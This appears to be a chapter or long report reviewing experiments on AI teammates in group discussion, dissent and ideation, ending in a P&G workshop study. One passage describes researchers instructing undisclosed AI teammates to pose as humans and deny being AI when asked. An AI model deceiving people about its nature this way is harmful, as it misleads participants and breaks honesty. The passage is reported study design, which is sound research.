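An idea spreads through a group only if somebody takes it up. If one employee of the jar company suggests a terrarium and another replies that the lid could hold a lamp, the group has a better idea than either brought. If both are busy reading a model's posts, the suggestion may get no reply. Experiments that count and score ideas can't detect these missed replies, so other researchers have analysed what people say to each other when an AI member is present. Most of them gave teams a decision to make or a problem to solve, so what they found applies to group ideation only by inference.

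### Whether people still answer each other

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, had undergraduates discuss a moral dilemma in a text chat for about 18 minutes. The teams had to decide whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit with a storm coming, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). Midway, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI member, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which wrote as a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr".

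The researchers used Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares the meaning of each message with the messages before it. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, defines the method's measures. Responsivity is how much a person responds to what teammates say, and social impact is how much teammates respond to that person. Newness is how much a person adds that nobody has said yet. In the jar example, the reply about the lamp raises the second employee's responsivity and the first employee's social impact. It also has some newness, whereas "yes, a terrarium" has almost none.

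In each of its 16 teams, the AI talked more than any student, but its messages had significantly less newness than the students'. Students in those teams scored about a third lower on responsivity and social impact than students in all-human teams. They also reported lower status (the sense that everyone had an equal say) and less belonging, although the difference in belonging was only borderline significant. The gap in responsivity did not grow during the session, so Nixon and colleagues think it was there from the start. The students' own messages had as much newness as those in all-human teams.

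Nixon and colleagues acknowledge a serious confound. Students with an AI teammate had one human colleague to answer, while students in all-human teams had two, so the lower scores in teams with an AI might come from having fewer people rather than from the AI. The experiment didn't include pairs of students without an AI, or trios of students with one, which would have helped separate these explanations.

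Students with an AI teammate also scored lower on participation. The score seems to compare each member's share of the talk with an equal share, so if the AI takes more than its share, the students' average must go down. In the laboratory's 2025 experiment, the score averaged 0 in all-human teams, 0.07 for the AI and −0.03 for the students working with it. The students' lower scores therefore may not mean that they wrote less, though SmarterArticles presents them as surprising because two people should have more room to talk than three.

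Graffius (2026) raises further objections in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The more an AI dominated the chat, the less valued its teammates felt (*r* = −0.52), but the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so quiet teams may have both left it more room and enjoyed the session less. The study also had no strong measure of decision quality, and it tested only one small model with one fixed persona.

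### The laboratory's earlier experiment

In the 2025 experiment, Choi and colleagues compared 37 all-human teams with 37 teams of two students and GPT-4. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by how much they would help people survive, for example after a crash landing on the moon. The two experiments had similar results for the AI but different results for the people. GPT-4's messages were about three times as long as the students' and had less newness (0.45 against 0.58).

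| | Students with an AI teammate | Students without one |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity, Nixon and colleagues | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Responsivity, Choi and colleagues | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Social impact, Nixon and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Social impact, Choi and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The 2025 experiment found small differences in favour of the teams with an AI, but they were not significant. The evidence that people respond less to each other when an AI takes part therefore comes only from the smaller of two experiments by the same laboratory.

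The 2025 result weakens the objection about team size, because those teams also had two students instead of three and their scores did not fall. But Choi and colleagues' definition of responsivity covers responses to any teammate, including the AI, so students who answered the AI instead of each other could have kept the same score. The studies also used different tasks and models. A team ranking 15 items has to discuss them one by one, which may keep people on the same subject more than a moral dilemma does.

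In the 2025 chat logs, once students recognised the AI by its long, flat messages, they used it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list again or say which items were left. This may explain why the AI added so little that was new, since a member with that job will mostly repeat what others have said. Students also asked it to confirm their judgments, and Choi and colleagues think this made them reason less, which resembles free riding. The AI also misread tone, replying that fire can't burn on the moon when a student typed "fire" as slang for excellent.

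An AI member may add more by posting ideas, as it did on the board that La Scala and colleagues studied, than by joining a discussion. Choi and colleagues note that results might differ between open-ended creative tasks and problems with a fixed answer.

### Other measures of the same thing

Results from other teams are mixed. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), learners who solved problems together wrote a median of 10 messages each without an AI, 12 with a supportive AI teammate and 11 with a contrarian one, and the differences were not significant. They shared the talking about equally in all three conditions. But students who had an AI member on a live idea board wrote fewer ideas, so an AI's effect on how much people write may depend on whether they are discussing one problem or listing ideas.

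*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) counts replies from one person to another in online discussions, a more direct measure than similarity of meaning. People replied to each other 0.48 times each without AI, 0.50 times when the AI participants had personas and 0.35 times when they were generic. Generic AI participants seem to crowd out human replies, but those with personas don't seem to. People who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who waited longer had typically left. No one in the discussions without AI got a reply that fast. Quick replies could help a company whose employees add to an idea board over several days, but they matter less in a meeting, where nobody is about to leave.

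In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomized trial from 2026, students in human-only teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than students with an AI collaborator did. These are only the students' impressions, but they could matter even if they are wrong, because people who feel that others ignore their ideas may stop offering them.

Less responsiveness is not always bad for ideation, since exchanging ideas can cause fixation. The greater risk to diversity is that people respond to the model instead of to each other. In Nixon and colleagues' teams, the AI's social impact did not differ significantly from the students', so its teammates took up what it wrote.

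### An AI's words and focus in human conversation

A model can also influence a conversation it takes no part in. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested this with 97 people who used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to suggest either warm, empathic replies or formal ones that followed company guidelines. Each person then spent about five minutes talking face to face with an interviewer, who did not know which version the person had used.

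People discussing complaints will use some of ChatGPT's words anyway, such as "response" and "please", which were common in both versions. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues counted how many words in each utterance matched what the speaker had seen from ChatGPT, then repeated the count using the words shown to a random person in the other group. Utterances had an average of 3.00 matching words in the first count and 2.79 in the second (p = 0.02), a difference of about one word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues also describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

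The effect is small but may involve more than vocabulary. The interviewer asked what approach a service team should take, so someone who had seen many apologies from ChatGPT might have recommended apologizing first. Similarly, an employee who consults a model before a meeting could bring its framing of the problem, even if she mentions none of its ideas.

In their other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call, working out hidden rules that determined whether a treasure chest was cursed. An AI "Puzzle Master" interrupted at fixed intervals with recorded messages. Its voice was human or robotic, and its hints were helpful or unhelpful, with five teams for each combination.

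After each message from the AI, teams talked more about the object it had mentioned than they did at other times. They also used the AI's words for things more often, with the share of mentions using them rising by about 6 percentage points overall and by 15 points when a human voice gave helpful hints. Yet 77 percent of participants did not see the AI as a member of the team. Teams given unhelpful hints resisted the AI's names for the central rules but still picked up its names for minor objects, which Riedl and colleagues take as a sign that people don't notice the influence.

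People solving a puzzle have good reason to follow a voice that gives hints. A person reading the same script might have had the same effect, and Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet probably would too. The result still fits the prediction from SIAM that people's ideas will follow the AI's. Riedl and colleagues warn that AI could narrow the range of people's thinking, but they did not measure that range, and their puzzle had only one solution.

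The researchers also counted pronouns as a sign of how close the teams were. Teams rarely said "we" when a human voice gave unhelpful hints, but seemed closest when a robotic voice gave them, perhaps because it is easier to unite against an obvious machine. With five teams in each condition, one or two unusually friendly teams could have produced this pattern.

### Facts that only one member knows

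Groups fail to use some of what their members know even without an AI. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain how this can happen with an example that can be adapted to uses for a jar. Suppose three employees are choosing between a terrarium and a candle holder, and there are seven arguments for the terrarium and four for the candle holder, all equally strong. Everyone knows all four arguments for the candle holder and the same one for the terrarium. Each person also knows two more arguments for the terrarium that the others don't. Each of them therefore knows four arguments for the candle holder and three for the terrarium, and prefers the candle holder, although together they know seven for the terrarium.

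Psychologists now call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best option only if members tell each other what they alone know. Stasser and Titus expected that members wouldn't, because people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of four people has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all four has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one.

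Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83 percent of groups chose A. When each member read only two of A's good points, 18 percent of groups did, although the group as a whole still had all eight. Discussion did not correct the mistake. In the groups where the information most favoured one rival, 25 percent of students preferred A before talking and 20 percent afterwards. After the discussion, students better remembered the good points of the candidate their group had chosen, most of which they had known beforehand.

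In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone knew than about facts that only one member knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the latter they discussed.

In ideation, the equivalent would be a beekeeper who never mentions wax because nobody else brings up bees. This is an inference, since groups in hidden-profile tasks only choose among options they are given. But much of the variety in a group's ideas also comes from knowledge that only one member has.

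### Whether an AI member brings those facts out

A model could help by reporting every fact it has, whether or not anyone else knows it. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this with 81 student teams in Germany, each choosing one of four applicants for an airline pilot job. The best applicant had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. Teams talked face to face for up to 30 minutes, and some could also use a laptop to consult "Alex", a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

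In one condition, the AI member, Alex, had all the facts. In another, Alex took the place of a third human and had only the facts that person would have had, so it recommended a wrong applicant. Nobody told the teams how much information Alex had.

| | No AI | AI with some of the facts | AI with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best applicant | 28% | 29% | 68% |
| Facts known to one member that came up | 39% | 58% | 79% |
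| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 41% | 79% |

The fully informed chatbot helped a great deal, but it had all the facts and could recommend the right applicant. Its success shows that many teams will accept a well-informed recommendation, even against their own first preferences, but not that the AI made people better at getting colleagues to share what they knew.

The partly informed chatbot is closer to what a company would have, because a model has no access to what the beekeeper has never written down. Teams with this version mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, but also more of the facts everyone knew, so the balance between the two was no better than without AI. They discussed the chatbot's own facts at length, trusted it less than other teams trusted the fully informed one, and did no better than teams without AI. In all eight teams that chose the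 best applicant, at least one person had preferred that applicant before the discussion.

Zercher and colleagues suggest that people doubted the chatbot's facts because no human in the team could confirm them. People might doubt a model's unusual ideas for the same reason, though they can try out a suggested use for a jar without anyone confirming it. These teams also had only two humans, and GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards. A better model would lack the same facts, but it might be better at asking for them.

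Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a model that was given none of the facts. In an online chat, 138 groups of three people each chose among three candidates for a faculty job. After each message, OpenAI's GPT-5 considered summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member or arguing for another option, and stepped in only if one of these seemed useful enough. It wrote to everyone together in some groups and to each person privately in others. Every group had three humans, so team size can't explain the results.

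With either a shared or a private AI facilitator, 56.5 percent of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent of groups without AI. People wrote about as many messages with a facilitator as without one. Six facts about the best candidate were each known to only one member. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of these facts, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitation brought up 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they chose the best candidate just as often.

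Better sharing of facts therefore doesn't fully explain the result. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a facilitator that helped people agree could raise the score even if it brought out no new facts. Groups with a facilitator voted unanimously more often, and their members wrote almost 60 percent more messages agreeing on a candidate.

That push toward agreement might help a jar team choose a product, but it could end the search too soon if the team is still collecting ideas. At that stage, the facilitator is probably most useful when it messages the quiet member, because it asks for ideas without supplying any.

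## Experiments on dissent

A facilitator that helps a group agree can also make it agree too soon. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for members wanting consensus so much that they stop examining the alternatives. If three of the jar company's employees like the terrarium, the fourth may keep her doubts to herself, and the team may stop looking for other uses. An AI member could make this worse by praising the terrarium, or could help by objecting to it. Psychologists studied how a lone objector affects a group long before a language model could take that role.

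### How a minority view changes other people's thinking

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds that any disagreement makes people think harder about an issue, but that the kind of thinking depends on who disagrees. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) reviews the evidence. When a majority disagrees with people, they tend to look for information that supports the majority, use its methods and adopt its position. When a minority disagrees, they consider the issue from more sides, though they don't necessarily study the minority's arguments. In the experiments reviewed, people who heard a consistent minority view searched for information on all sides, tried more strategies, found solutions that others missed and had more original ideas.

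A dissenting minority can help a group think without persuading anyone, so it doesn't have to be right. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees the others to think for themselves, "even if that person is wrong". Suppose one employee insists that the company should sell its jars as flutes. Her colleagues may be right that the flutes would never sell, but while working out why she believes in the idea, one of them may think of using a jar as a phone speaker.

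This would make a dissenter useful for ideation as well as for decisions. However, much of the evidence is about what individuals think or write after hearing a minority view, so it doesn't show how varied the whole group's ideas become.

### Real and assigned dissenters

Companies often appoint a devil's advocate to get the benefits of dissent without waiting for someone to disagree. To test whether an assigned objector works as well as a real one, researchers have to keep the objections the same and change only what people believe about the objector. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes such an experiment. Each participant discussed how much compensation an injured person should get with a group whose three other members sent messages written in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low, and the third either agreed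 too or argued for a high amount. When the third member argued for a high amount, some participants thought the view was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked for it. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated people's own thoughts from paraphrases of the messages.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. People in that experiment had to guess what the advocate really believed, so the 2001 experiment compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. People proposed more and better solutions to a problem with the authentic dissenter than with any of the three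 advocates.

The advocate who was known to believe the assigned position did less well than the authentic dissenter, so insincerity can't be the only problem. Being assigned the role seems to weaken the effect of dissent, perhaps because people can attribute the objections to the role and never have to wonder why a colleague sees things differently. Nemeth also says in the interview that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. According to Varol (2018), who summarises this research for a general audience, groups with an appointed devil's advocate showed hardly more original thinking than groups with no dissenter.

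A language model instructed to object is an assigned dissenter by this standard. It would argue the opposite side just as readily if prompted to, and colleagues who know this can dismiss its arguments in the same way. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They suggest that a model might avoid the half-hearted arguments of a person who doesn't believe the assigned position, and would spare that person the risk of annoying the group. But the arguments in the compensation experiment were identical, so a model's better arguments might not make up for its lack of conviction.

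### Telling everyone to criticize

A group can also encourage disagreement without appointing anyone to disagree. Osborn's rules forbid criticism because he thought it would stop people from offering ideas, and experiments on evaluation apprehension confirm that fear of judgment can do this. Nemeth and colleagues tested the rule at Berkeley on 52 groups of five women, one of whom only took notes. The groups had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Some received Osborn's instructions, including the ban on criticism. Others received nearly the same instructions but were told to debate and even criticize each other's ideas. The rest were told only to produce as many good solutions as they could.

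The groups told to criticize produced significantly more ideas than the groups without special instructions. If Osborn was right, they should have produced the fewest, or at least fewer than the groups that followed his rule. The groups with Osborn's rules did not differ reliably from either of the others. According to the abstract, debate was generally the better instruction, and the results held in a parallel experiment in France. In the American groups, however, the difference between debate and Osborn's rules was well within chance (*F* = 0.28). The American result is therefore good evidence that encouraging criticism does no great harm, but only weak evidence that it works better than forbidding criticism.

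After the discussion, each woman also wrote down any new ideas and any she had thought of earlier but not mentioned. Women who had been told to debate listed more of both than women without special instructions. So the debate did not bring out every idea, and a company that tries it should collect ideas again afterwards. The statistical tests on these later ideas treated women in the same group as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

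The experiment counted ideas but didn't measure their variety. It also had no nominal groups, in which people work alone and their ideas are pooled. Four people working that way would probably still produce more ideas than a group that debates. The experimenter had told everyone that criticism is helpful, so a woman whose idea was challenged had little reason to take it personally. A blunt remark from a colleague who hasn't been told this might have a very different effect.

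### Undisclosed AI teammates that agree or object

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put objecting and agreeing AI members into groups without telling the participants. They recruited 905 people online and formed 572 groups of three, many of which included one or two language models. Each person did a task alone, discussed it with the group in a text chat for 10 minutes, then did it alone again. One task was to rank 12 items by how much they would help survivors of a winter plane crash, and another was to decide how a driverless car should act when it must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. In the creative task, people invented the plot of a film about an advanced AI.

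A supportive AI praised ideas, asked for other people's views and tried to build agreement. A contrarian one challenged suggestions and interrupted consensus. Both wrote casually, with spelling mistakes, and denied being an AI if asked. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted a message half the time, or about 12 messages per discussion. Participants could barely tell AI and human teammates apart, identifying 31 percent of the AI teammates and 28 percent of the human ones as AI.

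Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether it was safe to take a risk on the team. Two raters who did not know which groups included an AI scored the quality of the discussions. In the main analysis, a contrarian AI lowered both measures, while a supportive one raised discussion quality and did not significantly change psychological safety. These results are for the creative task, which the statistical model used as the point of comparison. For each task, the table gives the difference in standard deviations between groups of two people with one AI and groups of three people.

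| | Film plot | Ethical dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian AI, psychological safety | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Contrarian AI, discussion quality | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Supportive AI, psychological safety | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Supportive AI, discussion quality | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |

A supportive AI improved the discussion by a similar amount in every task. A single contrarian AI was most harmful when people were inventing a plot. The differences between tasks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they may be smaller than they appear. With two contrarian AIs and only one person, psychological safety was 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations lower in all three tasks.

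The scoring guide for discussion quality rewards groups whose members build on each other's ideas and reach a clear consensus, and it penalises discussions in which members dismiss ideas. A group can therefore score poorly and still have good ideas. For example, a discussion of the jar in which someone keeps objecting to the terrarium would score badly, even if the objections led the others to a better product. The researchers had instructed the contrarian AI to dismiss ideas and interrupt consensus, so if the AI's messages counted towards the score, following these instructions lowered it. The supportive AI's instructions would likewise have raised it.

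The film plots that people wrote alone before and after the discussion are a better test of whether dissent helped them. Raters scored the plots for originality, detail and coherence. People whose group included one contrarian AI improved about as much as people in all-human groups (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations). With a supportive AI, the gain was 0.34 standard deviations larger than in all-human groups, but this could be due to chance. Neither result supports the idea that a contrarian AI makes people more creative. The experiment did not measure how varied each group's ideas were or compare plots between groups, so it can't show whether the supportive AI made the plots more alike.

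In the survival task, by contrast, people's own rankings improved 0.85 standard deviations more with a contrarian AI than in all-human groups. An objection can help someone notice a mistake in a ranking, whereas a film plot can't be wrong in the same way. Two supportive AIs also improved rankings, by 0.62 standard deviations, so some of the gain may come from the models' knowledge of survival rather than their attitude.

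The contrarian AI was also rude. Its prompt told it to be "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and suggested replies such as "whatever". People in the film groups may have felt unsafe because of this tone, and a polite objector might have done no harm. In groups with one person, one contrarian AI and one supportive AI, safety and quality in the film task were about the same as in all-human groups, which suggests that friendliness from another member can offset the effect. An experiment that varied tone and disagreement separately would show how much each contributes. Results from the groups that Nemeth and colleagues told to criticize suggest that disagreement can be harmless when everyone expects it.

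### Objecting to the group or to another AI

Chiang and colleagues had a model openly play devil's advocate in groups that also received advice from a different AI system, RiskComp. The 350 participants formed 120 groups, each of which began with three people, and judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone. The group then saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case by text and decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately made RiskComp unreliable by leaving Black defendants with few earlier offences out of its training data. In tests, its predictions were correct for 66 percent of defendants overall, but for only 48 percent of Black defendants with few earlier offences.

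OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four ways. It opposed either the majority's first opinion or RiskComp's prediction. For each target, it either posted three short critiques at the start and then stayed silent, or replied throughout the discussion to members who defended the view it opposed. Control groups had no devil's advocate.

Only the version of the advocate that replied throughout and opposed RiskComp made groups more accurate than the control groups, by 0.135 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The interval almost reaches zero, and with four versions tested, one such result could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from the kinds of defendant that RiskComp had been trained on, so the advocate did not clearly help where RiskComp was least accurate. Both versions that opposed the majority had little effect, although one was tested on only 17 groups,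 too few to detect a modest effect.

The groups with the more successful version wrote about 200 more words than the control groups, but seemed to enjoy the discussion least. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in the control groups, and were the least satisfied with their own performance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument causes discomfort even when it helps. As in the brainstorming experiments, enjoyment was a poor guide to how well groups performed.

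In the chat logs, some participants wrote that the advocate asked good questions, while others decided to ignore it because it repeated itself or kept asking about facts that nobody had. A newer model might avoid these faults, but it is harder to say whether it would persuade a majority that knows the AI has to object.

Opposing an AI's suggestion rather than a person's could be useful in ideation. If one model suggests a terrarium and a second explains why terrariums sell badly, none of the employees has to defend her own idea, and the objection might weaken the suggestion's anchoring effect. But this extrapolates from predictions about defendants, where the advocate challenged a yes-or-no answer. A jar team would have to think of something else to make, without guidance from the advocate's objection.

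### An AI that supports a junior colleague

In the experiments described so far, every person in a group had equal standing. In companies, the person with doubts is often the one with the least power, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation. The experiment divided 48 Koreans into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", who discussed in a chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually preferred an option that the seniors didn't. The seniors could also decide whether the junior received a bonus, although in the end everyone got the same pay.

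Each group made one decision without AI and one with a devil's advocate based on GPT-4o. About every eight messages, the AI summarised the leading view, acknowledged it and gently questioned it. Juniors rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 4.96 out of 7 with the AI and 4.08 without it, and with the process at 4.68 and 3.92. Seniors were also more satisfied with the AI, but by less. Juniors' psychological safety was 4.08 with the AI and 3.67 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

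Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, used the same roles and decisions with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group again made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI only raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rewrote and posted as its own opinion. The AI still raised its own counterarguments in these groups so that the seniors, who did not know the private channel existed, could not tell which objections came from the junior. The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safest.

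| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI raises counterarguments | AI also restates the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Counterarguments alone again made juniors more satisfied but did not change their psychological safety. (The small drop from 4.25 to 4.08 doesn't mean that anyone felt less safe, because the first column averages all 24 juniors and the others only 12 each.) The private channel was meant to raise psychological safety but lowered it by an estimated 1.4 points, based on a comparison of juniors' ratings with and without AI.

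Interviews suggest why. Some seniors said that they ignored the AI's messages because they came from an AI. Juniors lost nothing when the AI had thought of the objection itself, but those who had sent it the objection knew that their own opinion was being ignored and could not defend it as theirs. They also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait several turns for it to post, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One complained that the AI made the idea sound too formal.

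The average safety rating and its spread among juniors who received counterarguments are identical in the two papers, so the later experiment probably includes the groups from the earlier one. If so, the evidence in both papers that AI counterarguments satisfy juniors comes from the same 12 people. The evidence that the private channel harmed juniors also comes from 12 people, but their ratings fell sharply on several measures, including how much influence and support they felt they had.

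Higher satisfaction did not bring juniors much influence. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time across the experiment, and juniors who received counterarguments wrote no more than they did without AI. Juniors may have felt less alone but still been unable to change anything, and a manager who saw only the higher satisfaction ratings might conclude that dissent was now welcome.

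### Whether an AI brings out dissent or replaces it

An AI member could affect disagreement in at least three ways. It could voice objections that people would otherwise keep to themselves, its agreement could discourage people from objecting, or people could dismiss its objections because they know it has to make them. The experiments test some of these possibilities more than others, and mostly with groups making decisions rather than generating ideas.

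| Possibility | Evidence | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI voices dissent that people would suppress | Lee and colleagues tested this directly, with and without a private channel | Promoting a team leader, hiring a contractor |
| The AI's agreement discourages dissent | Yan and colleagues tested a supportive AI, but did not count people's objections | Film plot, ethical dilemma, survival ranking |
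| People discount the AI's assigned dissent | Chiang and colleagues tested open objections to the majority, and Lee and colleagues asked people how they reacted | Predicting reoffending, company decisions |

The argument for using an AI to voice suppressed dissent is that one ally can relieve a lone objector. A junior in the later experiment said that the AI's counterarguments made it clear that somebody else had a different opinion too. This resembles Nemeth's claim that one challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think or speak, but the juniors only felt better. They did type more with the private channel, 709 characters against 578 without AI, although the difference was not significant after correction. The AI may therefore have brought out some suppressed views while making the juniors who held them feel ignored.

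In ideation, people may hold back odd suggestions more often than objections. An anonymous board would hide who made a suggestion without an AI rewriting it, but Lee and colleagues point out that anonymity often fails in small groups because a distinctive opinion reveals its author. If only one employee keeps bees, everyone will know who suggested a jar for beeswax polish. A model could mix that suggestion in with its own, but the experiment on company decisions suggests that this is better than the beekeeper posting it herself only if the group takes AI suggestions seriously.

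An AI that agrees with the majority could plausibly increase the pressure to conform. Lee and colleagues designed their groups using research that found this pressure grows as a majority grows to about three people, then levels off. If an AI sides with two colleagues against a third, it could turn a majority of two into one of three, provided that people count it as a member. In a larger group, its agreement would add little. Yan and colleagues' supportive AI did not make people feel less safe, and it raised the rated quality of the discussion, which is evidence against strong intimidation. Neither result rules out conformity, because people can feel safe while going along with a pleasant colleague, and the raters gave credit for consensus.

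The best evidence that an AI can push people towards agreement is still the hiring experiment, in which groups with a GPT-5 facilitator voted unanimously more often. But the facilitator also sometimes argued for neglected options, so the experiment can't show which of its messages led people to agree.

The idea that people discount an AI's objections has the most support, though the tests were weak. The advocates that opposed the majority in Chiang and colleagues' experiment made no detectable difference, and some seniors in Lee and colleagues' study admitted to ignoring the AI. Seniors also noticed that it had no stable position, because it opposed whatever the group was leaning towards. Their response is as expected from Nemeth's work, in which the minorities that widened people's thinking were consistent. A model that argued for one product through a whole meeting might do better than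 one that changes sides, although it would still be following an instruction.

Yan and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Most participants did not realise the contrarian was an AI, so they had no reason to discount it as a machine or as someone playing a role. It helped them correct their survival rankings, as a real dissenter might, but it did not measurably improve their film plots. Hiding the AI is therefore not enough to make its dissent useful for creative work, at least when that dissent is dismissive. A company could hardly hide an AI in this way, because employees would feel deceived when they found out.

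An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving several jar teams the same polite objections in the middle of a brainstorming session. The objections would come from a colleague who believes them in some teams, a colleague openly assigned to object in others, and a labelled AI in the rest. Additional teams would have no objector. The experimenter would count the categories of ideas that the remaining members added afterwards, and the doubts they reported privately but had not voiced. If the labelled AI did about as well as the believer, people would not be discounting it. If it only matched the assigned colleague, the problem would be that the objector was assigned to object, which a better model would not fix.

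## Field experiments in companies

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers with no product to launch afterwards. Employees know their market, and their managers may read what they propose. Between May and July 2024, Lakhani, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and coauthors tested an AI with employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G). A second large experiment recruited online workers, but its researchers ran the resulting advertisements on a social media platform and counted the clicks.

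### A product workshop at Procter & Gamble

The experiment was a one-day online workshop for 791 P&G professionals in baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care. Some worked in research and development (R&D) and others in commercial roles, and on average they had spent more than ten years at the company. The researchers randomly assigned 154 to work alone without AI and 155 to work alone with it. The rest worked in pairs, with 115 pairs working without AI and 126 with it. Every pair combined an R&D specialist with a commercial colleague, as P&G's early-stage teams do, though most partners hardly knew each other.

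Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as how to persuade people who have never tried a type of product to start using it. They wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, knowing that business unit leaders would see the best proposals.

The AI was a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in July. Before using it, people received an hour of training and a list of suggested prompts. It answered only when somebody typed a question, so for the pairs it was closer to a shared assistant than to a group member that posts by itself.

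Twenty-two evaluators, who were MBA and engineering students or recent graduates, rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or with what help. Each proposal received about three ratings. In the April 2025 working paper on the experiment, Lakhani and coauthors report that evaluators' ratings correlated at only 0.20. This disagreement doesn't favour any condition, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

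P&G has given money to the Harvard institute where several of the researchers work, and four of the coauthors are P&G employees. Blind ratings protect the main comparisons from any bias this might cause, but they don't protect the choice of which results to emphasise.

### What the AI added

In the table, average quality is the difference from people who worked alone without AI, and the top tenth is the best-rated tenth of all proposals.

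| | Average quality (SD) | Proposals in the top tenth | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

Chance would not easily explain any of the three gains in average quality. But pairs with AI scored only 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it (p = 0.24). This comparison matters most to a manager who already has a team. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.39, so AI may have added nothing to the pairs, or about as much as it added to people working alone.

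Lakhani and coauthors emphasise that one person with AI did as well as two people without it. AI helped people working alone more than it helped pairs, so they suggest that roughly 60 percent of its benefit to people working alone came from doing what a colleague would have done. They call this estimate indicative, and the interval is so wide that the true share could be close to none or close to all.

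The design also set a low bar for pairs by comparing them with one person working alone. Research on brainstorming usually compares them with two people working separately, who here would have submitted two proposals. The better of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 SD above the mean, more than twice what pairs without AI gained over one person. P&G would have realised only part of that advantage, because it could not always tell which proposal was better. Still, the experiment doesn't show that pairing people was worth two salaries, with or without AI.

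Pairs with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth than people working alone without AI, which the researchers describe as roughly three times the chance. That comparison combines the effects of having a colleague and having a chatbot. Compared with pairs without AI, pairs with AI were 5.5 points more likely to reach the top tenth (about 19 of 126 pairs versus 11 of 115), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

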